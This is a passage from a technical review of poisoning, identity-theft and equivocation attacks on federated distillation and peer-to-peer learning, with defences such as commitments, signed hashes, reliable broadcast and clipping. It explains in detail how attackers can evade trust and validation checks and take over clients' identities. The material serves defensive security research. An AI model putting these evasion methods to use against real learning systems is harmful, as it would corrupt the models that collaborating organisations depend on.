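HIPS needs every honest client's prediction for every input before the attackers send their own, whereas LMA needs the honest average and CPA only the top class of that average. In *SoK*, a benchmark of poisoning attacks on parameter sharing, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the mimic attack in a class where malicious clients eavesdrop on honest updates or collude. In federated distillation, the attacker that Yu and colleagues describe knows nothing about the honest clients, so it could not copy them.

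Whether an attacker can obtain honest clients' predictions depends on the protocol. In FedDistill, the server returns only its model, so a client never sees another client's predictions. In FedMD, the server returns the average, which attackers can use to estimate the honest average of the last round but not the individual predictions. An eavesdropper on the network could read the individual predictions if the clients send them unencrypted. In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) recovered part of a client's weight matrix from captured network packets. After they turned on encryption, they could not do this without the session keys.

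Attackers without access to honest clients' predictions could train several substitute models honestly on similar data and, for each input, send the most harmful of those models' predictions. Roux and colleagues did not test this version, so it isn't clear how effective it would be compared with HIPS.

Attackers can most easily get honest clients' predictions when peers exchange them directly, because an attacker can wait until the others have sent theirs. The attack also needs little computation. With eleven honest clients and 100,000 public inputs, the attackers compare 1.1 million candidate vectors, which takes an ordinary computer seconds.

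Peers can prevent this by committing to their predictions first. Each peer publishes a cryptographic hash of its predictions and reveals the predictions only after it has received everyone else's hash. The hash must include the sender's name and the round number. Otherwise an attacker could copy an honest peer's hash and then copy the predictions once that peer reveals them. Commitments stop copying within a round, but they don't stop an attacker from using predictions from an earlier round or from its own substitute models.

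### Stolen and invented identities

Attackers can gain votes by inventing client identities or by stealing those of honest clients. An invented identity adds one vote for the attackers, while a stolen one also removes an honest vote. If four of 20 clients are malicious, they need 12 invented identities to reach half of the votes (16 of 32) but only six stolen ones (10 of 20). The robust rules fail when attackers hold more than half of the votes. For example, if attackers cast 11 identical votes out of 21, the geometric median returns their vote regardless of what the honest clients send.

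Changing names also defeats any rule that relies on a client's history, such as ExpGuard's shrinking weights. In this example, three honest clients score 0.5 in every round and two attackers score 1.6. The table shows the attackers' combined share of the weight if they keep their names and if they register under new names before each round, which resets their weights to 1.

| Round | Same names | New names each round |
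|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 2.4% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 62.1% |

The newcomers end up with more weight than the honest clients because weights can only shrink, so a client that has stayed for five rounds has a lower weight than one that has just arrived. The server could start newcomers at the lowest weight of any current client, but an honest hospital that joins late would then have almost no influence. Roux and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that attackers cannot change identity.

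Sabo and colleagues tested identity theft on Flower, a widely used federated learning framework. Their clients shared parameters, but the attack targeted admission to the federation, which works the same way whatever clients send. Five Raspberry Pi computers served as honest clients, and a sixth held a copy of client 2's private key. Connections were encrypted, both sides had to prove their identity, and each client also signed a timestamp with its key.

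While client 2 was connected, the server rejected the impostor because Flower allows only one active session per key. The team then forced client 2 off the wireless network with forged disconnection messages, which the network had no protection against. The impostor joined about 58 seconds later, or roughly one training round, and contributed two model updates. The server logged no authentication failure and treated the disconnection as an ordinary dropout. The experiment tested whether an impostor could join, and its updates did no visible damage to training.

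The server also created a new node identifier for the returning key, according to its log. A defence that attached its history to that identifier would give the impostor a clean record, while one that attached it to the key would give the impostor client 2's good record.

An attacker can also choose which clients to replace. In a separate test with ten clients and uneven data, Sabo and colleagues removed the two clients that held the most examples of two particular classes. Final accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and training took seven rounds instead of four to reach about 50% accuracy. An attacker who took over those two identities would remove the same knowledge and also gain two votes.

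### Signatures, admission checks and duplicate detection

Digital signatures let the server verify that a message came from the holder of a particular key, so an outsider can't send predictions in another client's name. If the signature also covers the round number, an attacker can't resend an honest client's poor first-round predictions in the last round. Signatures don't help if the attacker steals a key, as the Flower experiment shows, or generates a hundred keys of its own. They also don't prevent copying, since a HIPS attacker signs the copied prediction with its own valid key.

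Admission control guards against invented identities. A consortium of hospitals can issue one certificate to each member, so an attacker gets only as many votes as it has certificates. But a member can still turn malicious, or a thief can use its certificate. Open federations of phones or sensors have no natural authority to decide who counts as one participant. Sabo and colleagues suggest that devices prove cryptographically that they are the original hardware, but leave the design of such a check to future work.

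The server can check for copying by looking for predictions that are too similar. Two honest neural networks almost never produce identical vectors, so ten identical predictions for one input are strong evidence of HIPS or a mimic. The server can't tell which of the ten came first, and discarding all of them would let attackers exclude any honest client's prediction by copying it. The server can instead count them as one vote, which keeps the honest client's vote and removes the attackers' influence on that input. Comparing all 190 pairs of 20 clients over 100,000 images with ten classes takes 190 million subtractions, which is a negligible amount of computation.

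The attackers can respond by varying their predictions. On the second picture above, an attacker could send 90% of D's prediction plus 10% of A's, which is (0.16, 0.74, 0.10). This vector is still inside the hull, is 0.085 away from D's, and does nearly as much damage. To catch it, the server would have to merge all predictions within about 0.1 of one another. On an easy picture, where eleven honest clients all give cat about 0.95, that rule would reduce their eleven votes to one, while nine attackers who spread out their predictions could keep most of their votes.

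Comparing whole messages is safer, because colluding HIPS attackers resemble one another on every input, while honest clients agree closely only on easy ones. The attackers could respond by copying different honest clients, but then they would no longer all send the most harmful prediction. Roux and colleagues did not test HIPS against any such check. The check would not work in TallyTrain, where peers send only the index of their top class and identical votes are normal.

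Duplicate checks also conflict with privacy. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the clients' messages, hides the individual messages that the server would need to compare. Tijani and colleagues make this point about defences that compare parameters. In their own method, clients report small tables of logits instead, but copying can defeat it too. If two attackers among ten clients resend an honest client's table, two of the six distances in each attacker's score are zero, which makes the attackers look unusually trustworthy.

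*Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* (2024) deals with a related forgery among peers that exchange logits. Each peer chooses its neighbours by comparing short codes that summarise their models, and an attacker can forge a code to look similar to its victim. The victim therefore checks whether the logits it receives match the similarity indicated by the code, and gives most weight to its own evaluation of those logits, including on randomly altered inputs. The paper argues that an attacker who passes these checks has to contribute valid knowledge, so the attack defeats itself. HIPS gives reason to doubt this, because all of its votes are predictions that honest clients made, and choosing the worst of them for each input still lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 20 points.

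## Sending different predictions to different receivers

In a network without a server, a malicious peer can tell one receiver that an image shows a dog and another that the same image shows a ship. This is called equivocation in distributed computing. The peer can do this under its own identity and without stealing anyone's predictions, as long as the two receivers don't compare what they got.

### Which protocols allow it

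When peers exchange predictions directly, each receiver builds its own label from the messages that reach it. For receiver i and public input x, the label is

$$\psi_i(x)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,Y_{j\to i}(x)$$

where w_ij is the weight that i gives to peer j (and to itself), and Y_{j→i} is the prediction that j sends to i. An honest peer's vector is the same for every i. For peers that share parameters, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, found that this kind of direct access makes any malicious user as powerful as the server would be in ordinary federated learning, including the power to steer honest users' updates.

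This attack is impossible when all clients receive the same average, as in FedMD or the setting of Roux and colleagues. An attacker can still corrupt that average, but every client then receives the same corrupted label.

An attacker that sends only one message can still affect clients differently if the server computes a personal average for each client. *FedCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a server for shared parameters. It gives client k the model Σ_i p_ki w_i, where w_i are the parameters from client i and the weight p_ki grows with the similarity between the updates of clients k and i. A server could combine predictions in the same way. An attacker could then choose its victims by resembling them, because its message would get more weight in the averages of similar clients. FedCAP also removes clients whose updates grow unusually large, but this check wouldn't work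 on predictions, because the Euclidean norm of a probability vector never exceeds 1.

### Two victims and two lies

Suppose that for one picture, the predictions from receiver A's honest sources average (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) for cat, dog and ship, while those from receiver B's honest sources average (0.05, 0.6, 0.35). Both receivers give the attacker a weight of 0.25, so each receiver's label is 0.75 times its honest average plus 0.25 times the prediction the attacker sends it.

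| Attacker sends | A's label | B's label | Labels overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to both | (0.450, 0.513, 0.038) | (0.038, 0.700, 0.263) | A |
| Ship to both | (0.450, 0.263, 0.288) | (0.038, 0.450, 0.513) | B |
| Half dog, half ship to both | (0.450, 0.388, 0.163) | (0.038, 0.575, 0.388) | None |
| Dog to A, ship to B | (0.450, 0.513, 0.038) | (0.038, 0.450, 0.513) | Both |

No other message sent to both receivers does better. For A, dog trails cat by 0.25 and the honest sources have three times the attacker's weight, so the attacker's probability for dog must exceed its probability for cat by more than 0.75 to overturn the label. Overturning B's label requires ship to exceed dog by more than 0.75. One vector cannot do both, because dog and ship would each need a probability above 0.75 and the total cannot exceed 1. The attacker cannot promote the third-placed class for either receiver,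 since that would take a lead of 1.65.

The picture has only one true class, so A and B can't both have been right before the attack. If it shows a dog, the false prediction sent to A even corrects A's label. But the arithmetic also works when both start out right, for example if the picture shows a cat and B's honest average is (0.6, 0.05, 0.35) instead. Both receivers then begin with "cat", but A's runner-up is dog and B's is ship. Pushing each receiver toward its own runner-up, the false class that needs the smallest change, makes both labels wrong, which no common message can do.

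The gain from separate messages depends on the honest margin. With honest margins of 0.1 instead of 0.25, the attacker needs a lead of only 0.3 for each false class, so a single message with half its probability on dog and half on ship overturns both labels. At an attacker weight of 0.25, two receivers with equal margins and different runner-ups need separate messages only if the margins lie between about 0.17 and 0.33. One message is enough for smaller margins, while even separate messages fail for larger ones. If more receivers have different runner-ups, the lower limit falls because one message has to divide its probability among more classes.

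Two colluding attackers can get the same result from a personalising server. Suppose the first attacker resembles A, so its weight is 0.25 in A's label and 0.05 in B's, and the second attacker's weights are the reverse. The first sends dog and the second sends ship. A's label becomes (0.42, 0.495, 0.085) and B's becomes (0.035, 0.47, 0.495), so the top class changes to dog for A and to ship for B. Each attacker sends only one message, but the server's weights make it mainly affect the intended victim.

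### Splitting a network that would otherwise agree

When every peer receives predictions from all the others and weights them equally, the honest predictions have the same average for every receiver. The most harmful valid vector is therefore the same for every receiver, so sending different vectors to different receivers doesn't overturn more labels, though it can stop the peers from agreeing.

Suppose 20 peers vote with their top class, as in TallyTrain. Nine honest peers vote cat, eight honest peers vote dog, and three peers are malicious. If the malicious peers send "cat" to half of the peers and "dog" to the other half, the first half counts 12 to 8 for cat and the second half counts 11 to 9 for dog. The peers no longer compute the same histogram, so the network stops being equivalent to one with a central relay.

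Achanta and Reed argue that plurality voting tolerates malicious peers when they make up fewer than half of all peers and the honest majority agrees on the input, and that averaging full probability vectors has no equivalent guarantee. If all 17 honest peers vote cat, the other three can't change any receiver's top class, even by sending different votes to different receivers. But the guarantee doesn't cover inputs on which the honest peers split nine to eight, and an attacker would pick inputs like these. Achanta and Reed object to averaging because one confidently wrong vector of sufficient magnitude can shift the mean, but this objection applies fully only to raw logits, not to valid probability vectors.

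### The most harmful message that a receiver accepts

Receivers rarely weight all peers equally. Most peer-to-peer protocols have a trust rule, which turns the attacker's task into a separate problem for each receiver:

$$\max_{Y_{j\to i}}\ \sum_x \mathcal L\big(\psi_i(x),\,\psi^H_i(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T_i(Y_{j\to i})\ge t_i$$

Here ψ_i^H is the label that i would have computed without the attack, T_i is the trust score that i gives to the message, and t_i is the lowest score it accepts. Many rules have no sharp threshold and lower the weight w_ij as the score falls. Against these rules, the attacker maximises the product of w_ij and the distance between its message and the honest average.

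An attacker limited to one message has to satisfy all receivers' trust rules at once, and one receiver may accept a false prediction that another would reject. Sending separate messages removes that conflict. The attacker can still send everyone the same vector, so the best attack with separate messages is at least as strong as the best attack with a single message. An attacker could also copy a different honest client for each receiver, choosing the one whose error that receiver is most likely to accept.

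### Trust based on agreement

Fan, Mendler-Dünner and Jaggi (2023), in *Collaborative Learning via Prediction Consensus*, let each peer trust those who agree with it. Every peer sends its probability vectors on a shared unlabelled dataset to all others. Receiver i then scores peer j as follows:

1. For each public input, it computes the cosine similarity between its own prediction and j's.
2. It multiplies the similarity by 1/H, where H is the entropy of its own prediction. Entropy is low for a confident prediction, so inputs about which i is confident count more.
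3. It averages the results over the dataset to get a score γ_ij.
4. It divides by the sum of all scores, so that its weights w_ij add up to 1.

The receiver trains on both its own labelled data and the weighted labels, and recomputes the weights every round. A receiver always agrees perfectly with itself, so it gives its own predictions the largest weight, hence the name "self-confident" trust. As the peers' predictions converge, every weight approaches 1/N.

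The experiments used ten clients with uneven data. In one setting, two clients had trained on completely flipped labels. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, excluding the two bad clients.

| Data | Clients with flipped labels | Training alone | Equal weights | Trust weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 47.5 | 61.8 | 61.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 of 10 | 47.0 | 59.6 | 60.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 17.8 | 31.1 | 30.8 |
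| CIFAR-100 | 2 of 10 | 17.1 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Trust weights recovered most of the two or three points lost to the bad clients, which ended up with the lowest trust. But these clients honestly reported their badly trained models' predictions, and sent the same predictions to everyone. Fan and colleagues state that they assume honest communication, so they did not test attackers who send different predictions to different receivers.

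The formula suggests that such an attacker would lie on the inputs the receiver is uncertain about, where a lie has the most effect and the trust rule gives the least weight to disagreement. Suppose half of the public inputs are clear to the receiver, which predicts (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for them, and half are like A's picture, with (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). The entropy weighting makes each clear input count about 7.4 times as much as an unclear one. An attacker that copies the receiver on the clear inputs and puts probability 1 on the runner-up class for the rest scores 94% as high as a peer that agrees perfectly. Among ten peers it would have about a tenth of the weight, so three colluders could overturn a margin of 0.25 between the top two classes.

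Fan and colleagues expect some protection even against peers that deliberately send false labels. They argue that these labels would conflict with the other peers' private data, so the peers would fail to agree rather than agree on something harmful. One reason to doubt this is that their theory assumes networks large enough to fit the private data and the shared labels at once. Such a network could also fit false labels on public pictures that resemble none of its private ones.

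### Trust based on validation

Lanier, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Neighbor Trust for Collaborative Deployment in Model-Agnostic Decentralized Learning*, base trust on labelled examples instead. Their protocol, LNTrust, has no common public dataset. Each node sends its own inputs to its neighbours, and they return predictions:

1. Each node first trains alone, then sets aside a labelled validation set.
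2. It asks every neighbour to classify the validation images and records the neighbour's accuracy on each class.
3. It summarises each neighbour in six numbers, such as its accuracy on the classes that the node sees most and the overlap between their class mixtures.
4. A small neural network turns the six numbers into a weight. The node trains this network so that the weighted combination of predictions fits its validation labels.
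5. The node asks its neighbours about unlabelled images and trains on the weighted answers, keeping only images where the combination is confident.
6. From time to time it tests the neighbours again and refits the weights.

A gate reduces the influence of poor neighbours. It multiplies the distillation loss by the ratio of the neighbours' combined validation accuracy to the node's own, up to a maximum of 1. If a node reaches 80% accuracy and its neighbours together reach 40%, the gate halves the loss. It removes the loss entirely only if the neighbours' combined predictions are wrong on every validation example.

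With 50 nodes, sparse connections and uneven data, LNTrust reached 86.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.5% for the best other method that exchanges only outputs and 79.1% for nodes training alone. Part of the gain comes from consulting neighbours again when the models are in use, which gives an attacker a second opportunity to send false predictions. Lanier and colleagues leave adversarial neighbours to future work, so they did not test attackers that send different predictions to different neighbours.

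Validation would catch a neighbour that always lies. A more careful attacker would answer the test questions truthfully and lie about the unlabelled images. It may be able to recognise the test images, because the first test comes before any distillation and a node that reuses its validation images will send the same ones again. The truthful answers would let the attacker keep its weight and keep the gate open. Lanier and colleagues also prove a bound on how far distillation can pull a node away from purely supervised training, but the bound depends on the gate, so it is only as reliable as the answers to the test questions.

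The confidence filter helps more. In the example with A and B, the two overturned labels have a top probability of only 0.51, so a threshold of 0.55 would discard both. An attacker with a weight of 0.4 would pass the filter, since A's label would then give dog 0.61. Weights that high may not be unusual. Lanier and colleagues show one node with seven neighbours that concentrates its trust on two well-connected nodes with larger models. Well-connected nodes like these would be attractive targets, because many nodes trust them for good reason.

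### The dissensus attack on shared parameters

No published experiment appears to measure what happens when attackers send different false predictions to different receivers. The nearest evidence comes from peers that share parameters. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, study networks in which each worker repeatedly averages its parameters x_i with its neighbours', using weights W_ij. Their dissensus attack aims to keep honest workers from agreeing. An attacker j sends worker i

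$$x_j = x_i-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\sum_{k\ \text{honest}}W_{ik}(x_k-x_i)}{\sum_{k\ \text{Byzantine}}W_{ik}}$$

where both sums run over i's neighbours. The numerator is the total pull of the honest neighbours on worker i. The attacker sends a point on the opposite side of x_i, far enough away to cancel that pull. At ε = 1 the worker ends the round exactly where it began, as if it had received no messages, and a larger ε pushes it away from its honest neighbours.

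For example, two honest workers hold the values 0 and 2, and every participant has a weight of one third. The attacker sends −2 to the first worker and 4 to the second. The first computes (0 + 2 − 2)/3 = 0 and the second (2 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2, so neither value changes. The attacker's two messages average 1, the correct consensus. A server that received only this average would detect nothing wrong, and the average would do no harm.

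He and colleagues state that in a fully connected network the perturbations cancel and the workers recover the correct consensus. Their proof shows that the perturbations sum to zero over all receivers, so the attack doesn't change the average of the honest workers. But full connection alone doesn't stop the attack on individual workers. The example is fully connected, and neither worker moves as long as the attacker can send each a separate message.

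To measure the damage, they built a network of two tightly connected groups joined by a single link and placed attackers next to that link in each group. Accuracy dropped significantly as the attackers' share of the weight grew. With a large share, a model averaged over all workers did worse than one averaged within either group, a sign that the two groups had converged to different solutions. They also point out that the attackers' share of the weight at each honest worker matters, not their share of the network's nodes, because an attacker can send a different message along every link.

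An attacker can also cancel honest peers' influence on a receiver when participants share predictions, but only within the limits of the simplex. Suppose a receiver predicts (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), two honest peers predict (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and all four participants have a weight of 0.25. To cancel the peers' influence fully, the attacker would have to send (−0.1, 0.95, 0.15), which is not a valid prediction. The closest valid choice along the same line is (0, 0.858, 0.142), at ε = 0.83. The attacker can therefore cancel five sixths of what the receiver would have learned from its peers on this input, but it can't push the receiver in the opposite direction.

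The accuracy losses seen with parameter averaging don't carry over to peers that exchange predictions. Averaging the parameters of networks that have settled on different solutions can ruin the result, but these peers never average their networks. If they stop agreeing, each falls back towards the accuracy it could reach alone.

He and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to bounded values. Every worker holds a 0 or a 1, and two groups share a single link. One attacker, connected to both, poses to the first group as a member of a group whose values contradict those arriving over the honest link. The first group receives 0 from one source and 1 from the other, and cannot tell from the messages which is real. Any algorithm must then make a large error in at least one of the possible cases, even though the attacker controls only two links. The same could happen in federated distillation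 with the probability of "cat", but peers there, unlike the workers in the proof, own labelled data and can check which source classifies it better.

### Comparing signed hashes

Receivers can expose equivocation by comparing what they received. A cryptographic hash makes this cheap, because it condenses a message of any length into 32 bytes that change if any part of the message changes:

1. Each sender signs a hash of its predictions together with its name and the round number, and sends it along with the predictions.
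2. Each receiver checks that the hash matches the predictions.
3. Each receiver forwards the signed hashes to the other receivers.
4. If two receivers hold different hashes with the same sender's signature for the same round, they have proof that the sender equivocated, and all peers can discard its messages.

With 20 peers, 100,000 public inputs, ten classes and four bytes per number, each table of predictions takes 4 MB. The peers exchange 380 tables per round, or 1.52 GB. A signed hash of a table takes about 96 bytes. If each receiver forwards every hash it gets to the 18 other receivers, this adds 0.66 MB in all, less than 0.05% of the traffic. If peers send only one byte per input, the predictions shrink to 38 MB and the hashes add 1.7%. Hash traffic grows with the cube of the number of peers, but with 100 peers sending full tables it would still be only 93 MB, compared with 40 GB of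 predictions.

The receivers have to finish comparing before they train, or they will already have learned the false labels. They also need a route to each other that the attackers don't control. In a sparse network, A and B may have no honest neighbour in common, and a malicious relay can drop the hash that would expose its accomplice. Signatures require every peer to know every other peer's key, which He and colleagues consider unrealistic on general networks.

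### Reliable broadcast

Reliable broadcast gives a stronger guarantee than detection. Either all honest receivers accept the same message from a sender, or none accepts any. The classic version works without signatures if fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty.

Three nodes are enough to show where the limit comes from. Suppose a malicious sender tells A "cat" and B "dog". When A and B compare, B reports that it heard "dog". A cannot tell whether the sender sent them different predictions or B is lying about what it received.

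With 20 peers, at most six may be faulty. Each receiver sends all the others the hash of the table it received, and accepts a table only when at least 14 peers report the same hash. Any two groups of 14 peers share at least eight members, of whom at least two are honest. Honest peers never report two different hashes, so two different tables cannot both be accepted. A second exchange of confirmations ensures that if one honest peer accepts a table, all honest peers eventually do.

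| Method, for 20 peers | Extra traffic per round | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing signed hashes | 0.66 MB | An honest route between the victims |
| Reliable broadcast that repeats hashes | about 1.5 MB | At most six faulty peers |
| Reliable broadcast that repeats whole tables | about 61 GB | At most six faulty peers |

He and colleagues object that broadcast with signatures is very inefficient because its communication grows with the square of the number of workers. This objection is weak for predictions, because peers that all send each other their tables already generate quadratic traffic, and the repeated messages can be hashes. The limit on faulty nodes is a greater problem. The main tests by Roux and colleagues had nine attackers out of 20, and reliable broadcast without signatures guarantees nothing with that many. Protocols with signatures can tolerate more attackers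 if messages arrive on time.

Under broadcast, a single attacker must send every receiver the same predictions, so in the example with A and B it can overturn one of the two labels but not both. Broadcast doesn't stop the two colluders who each target one victim, because each of them already sends everyone the same table.

### Judging or limiting each message locally

Receivers can also judge messages without comparing them. If a receiver knows the labels of 1,000 of the 100,000 public inputs and keeps secret which ones they are, it can check every sender's accuracy without extra communication. An honest sender that is wrong on 15% of inputs makes about 150 errors among the 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 11. An attacker that otherwise matches this sender but lies on a random 5% of inputs makes about 192 errors, enough for the receiver to detect it. If it lies on only 1%, it makes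 about 158, too few extra errors to distinguish it from an honest sender. With uneven data, honest senders differ in accuracy by much more than 11 errors, so the receiver would have to tolerate lies on more inputs.

In *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning*, each peer holds labelled reference inputs and reduces a sender's weight exponentially as the sender's loss on them rises. The peer trains on the sender's answers to the same inputs, so an attacker can't answer correctly when it is scored and falsely when it is used for training, as it might in LNTrust. In the paper's poisoning test, some clients repeatedly reset their models to random parameters. Accuracy hardly changed when 20% or 40% of clients did this and fluctuated moderately at 60%. This test also doesn't cover receiver-specific predictions, because a freshly reset model gives poor predictions to every receiver.

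He and colleagues propose ClippedGossip, which limits the effect of each message instead of judging whether it is honest. A receiver measures how far a message lies from its own value and, if the distance exceeds a radius τ, moves the message closer until the distance equals τ. An attacker with weight w can then shift the receiver by at most wτ, whatever it sends to anyone else. If A predicts (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) and uses a radius of 0.3, clipping changes a vote of probability 1 for dog to (0.397, 0.570, 0.033). With a weight of 0.25 for the attacker and peers that agree with A, the label becomes (0.549, 0.405, 0.046), which is still "cat".

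When workers shared parameters, with two attackers and nine or ten honest workers, ClippedGossip was consistently the best of the rules tested and the geometric median was second. ClippedGossip also passed information between two groups that had trained on different digits and shared a single link. The geometric median reached only about 50% accuracy there, even without an attacker, because it discarded the one message from the other group. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) develops new clipping rules for the same kind of network and claims tight convergence results. If clients shared predictions instead, clipping would shrink the predictions of the only client that recognises ships as much as an attacker's, an effect these tests don't measure.

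### When honest senders also give different answers

Hash comparison and reliable broadcast assume that an honest sender sends everyone the same message. They would suit prediction consensus, where each peer sends the same table to all others. In LNTrust, each node asks about its own images, so two receivers usually have no answers to the same question to compare. *Trust-free Personalized Decentralized Learning* has each peer crop its reference images at random or add noise before sending them, to stop attackers from memorising the right answers. Two receivers who start from the same photograph then get slightly different predictions from an honest model, and the hashes of those predictions differ completely, as they would if the sender had lied.

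That paper does use hashes, but only to commit peers to their rankings of one another, not to their predictions.

In personalised protocols, two receivers could instead secretly agree on the same 100 images, altered identically, mix them into their queries in the same round, and compare the signed answers. An honest sender's answers would match up to rounding. If an attacker gives the two receivers different answers on 5% of images, the chance that none of the 100 shared images would reveal this is about 0.6%. The check adds little traffic, since the answers take 4 kB per receiver and the images about 300 kB at CIFAR-10's size, but it works only for pairs of receivers that can reach and trust each other. It also can't detect an attacker that answers consistently on shared images and lies only about images that a single receiver would ask about.
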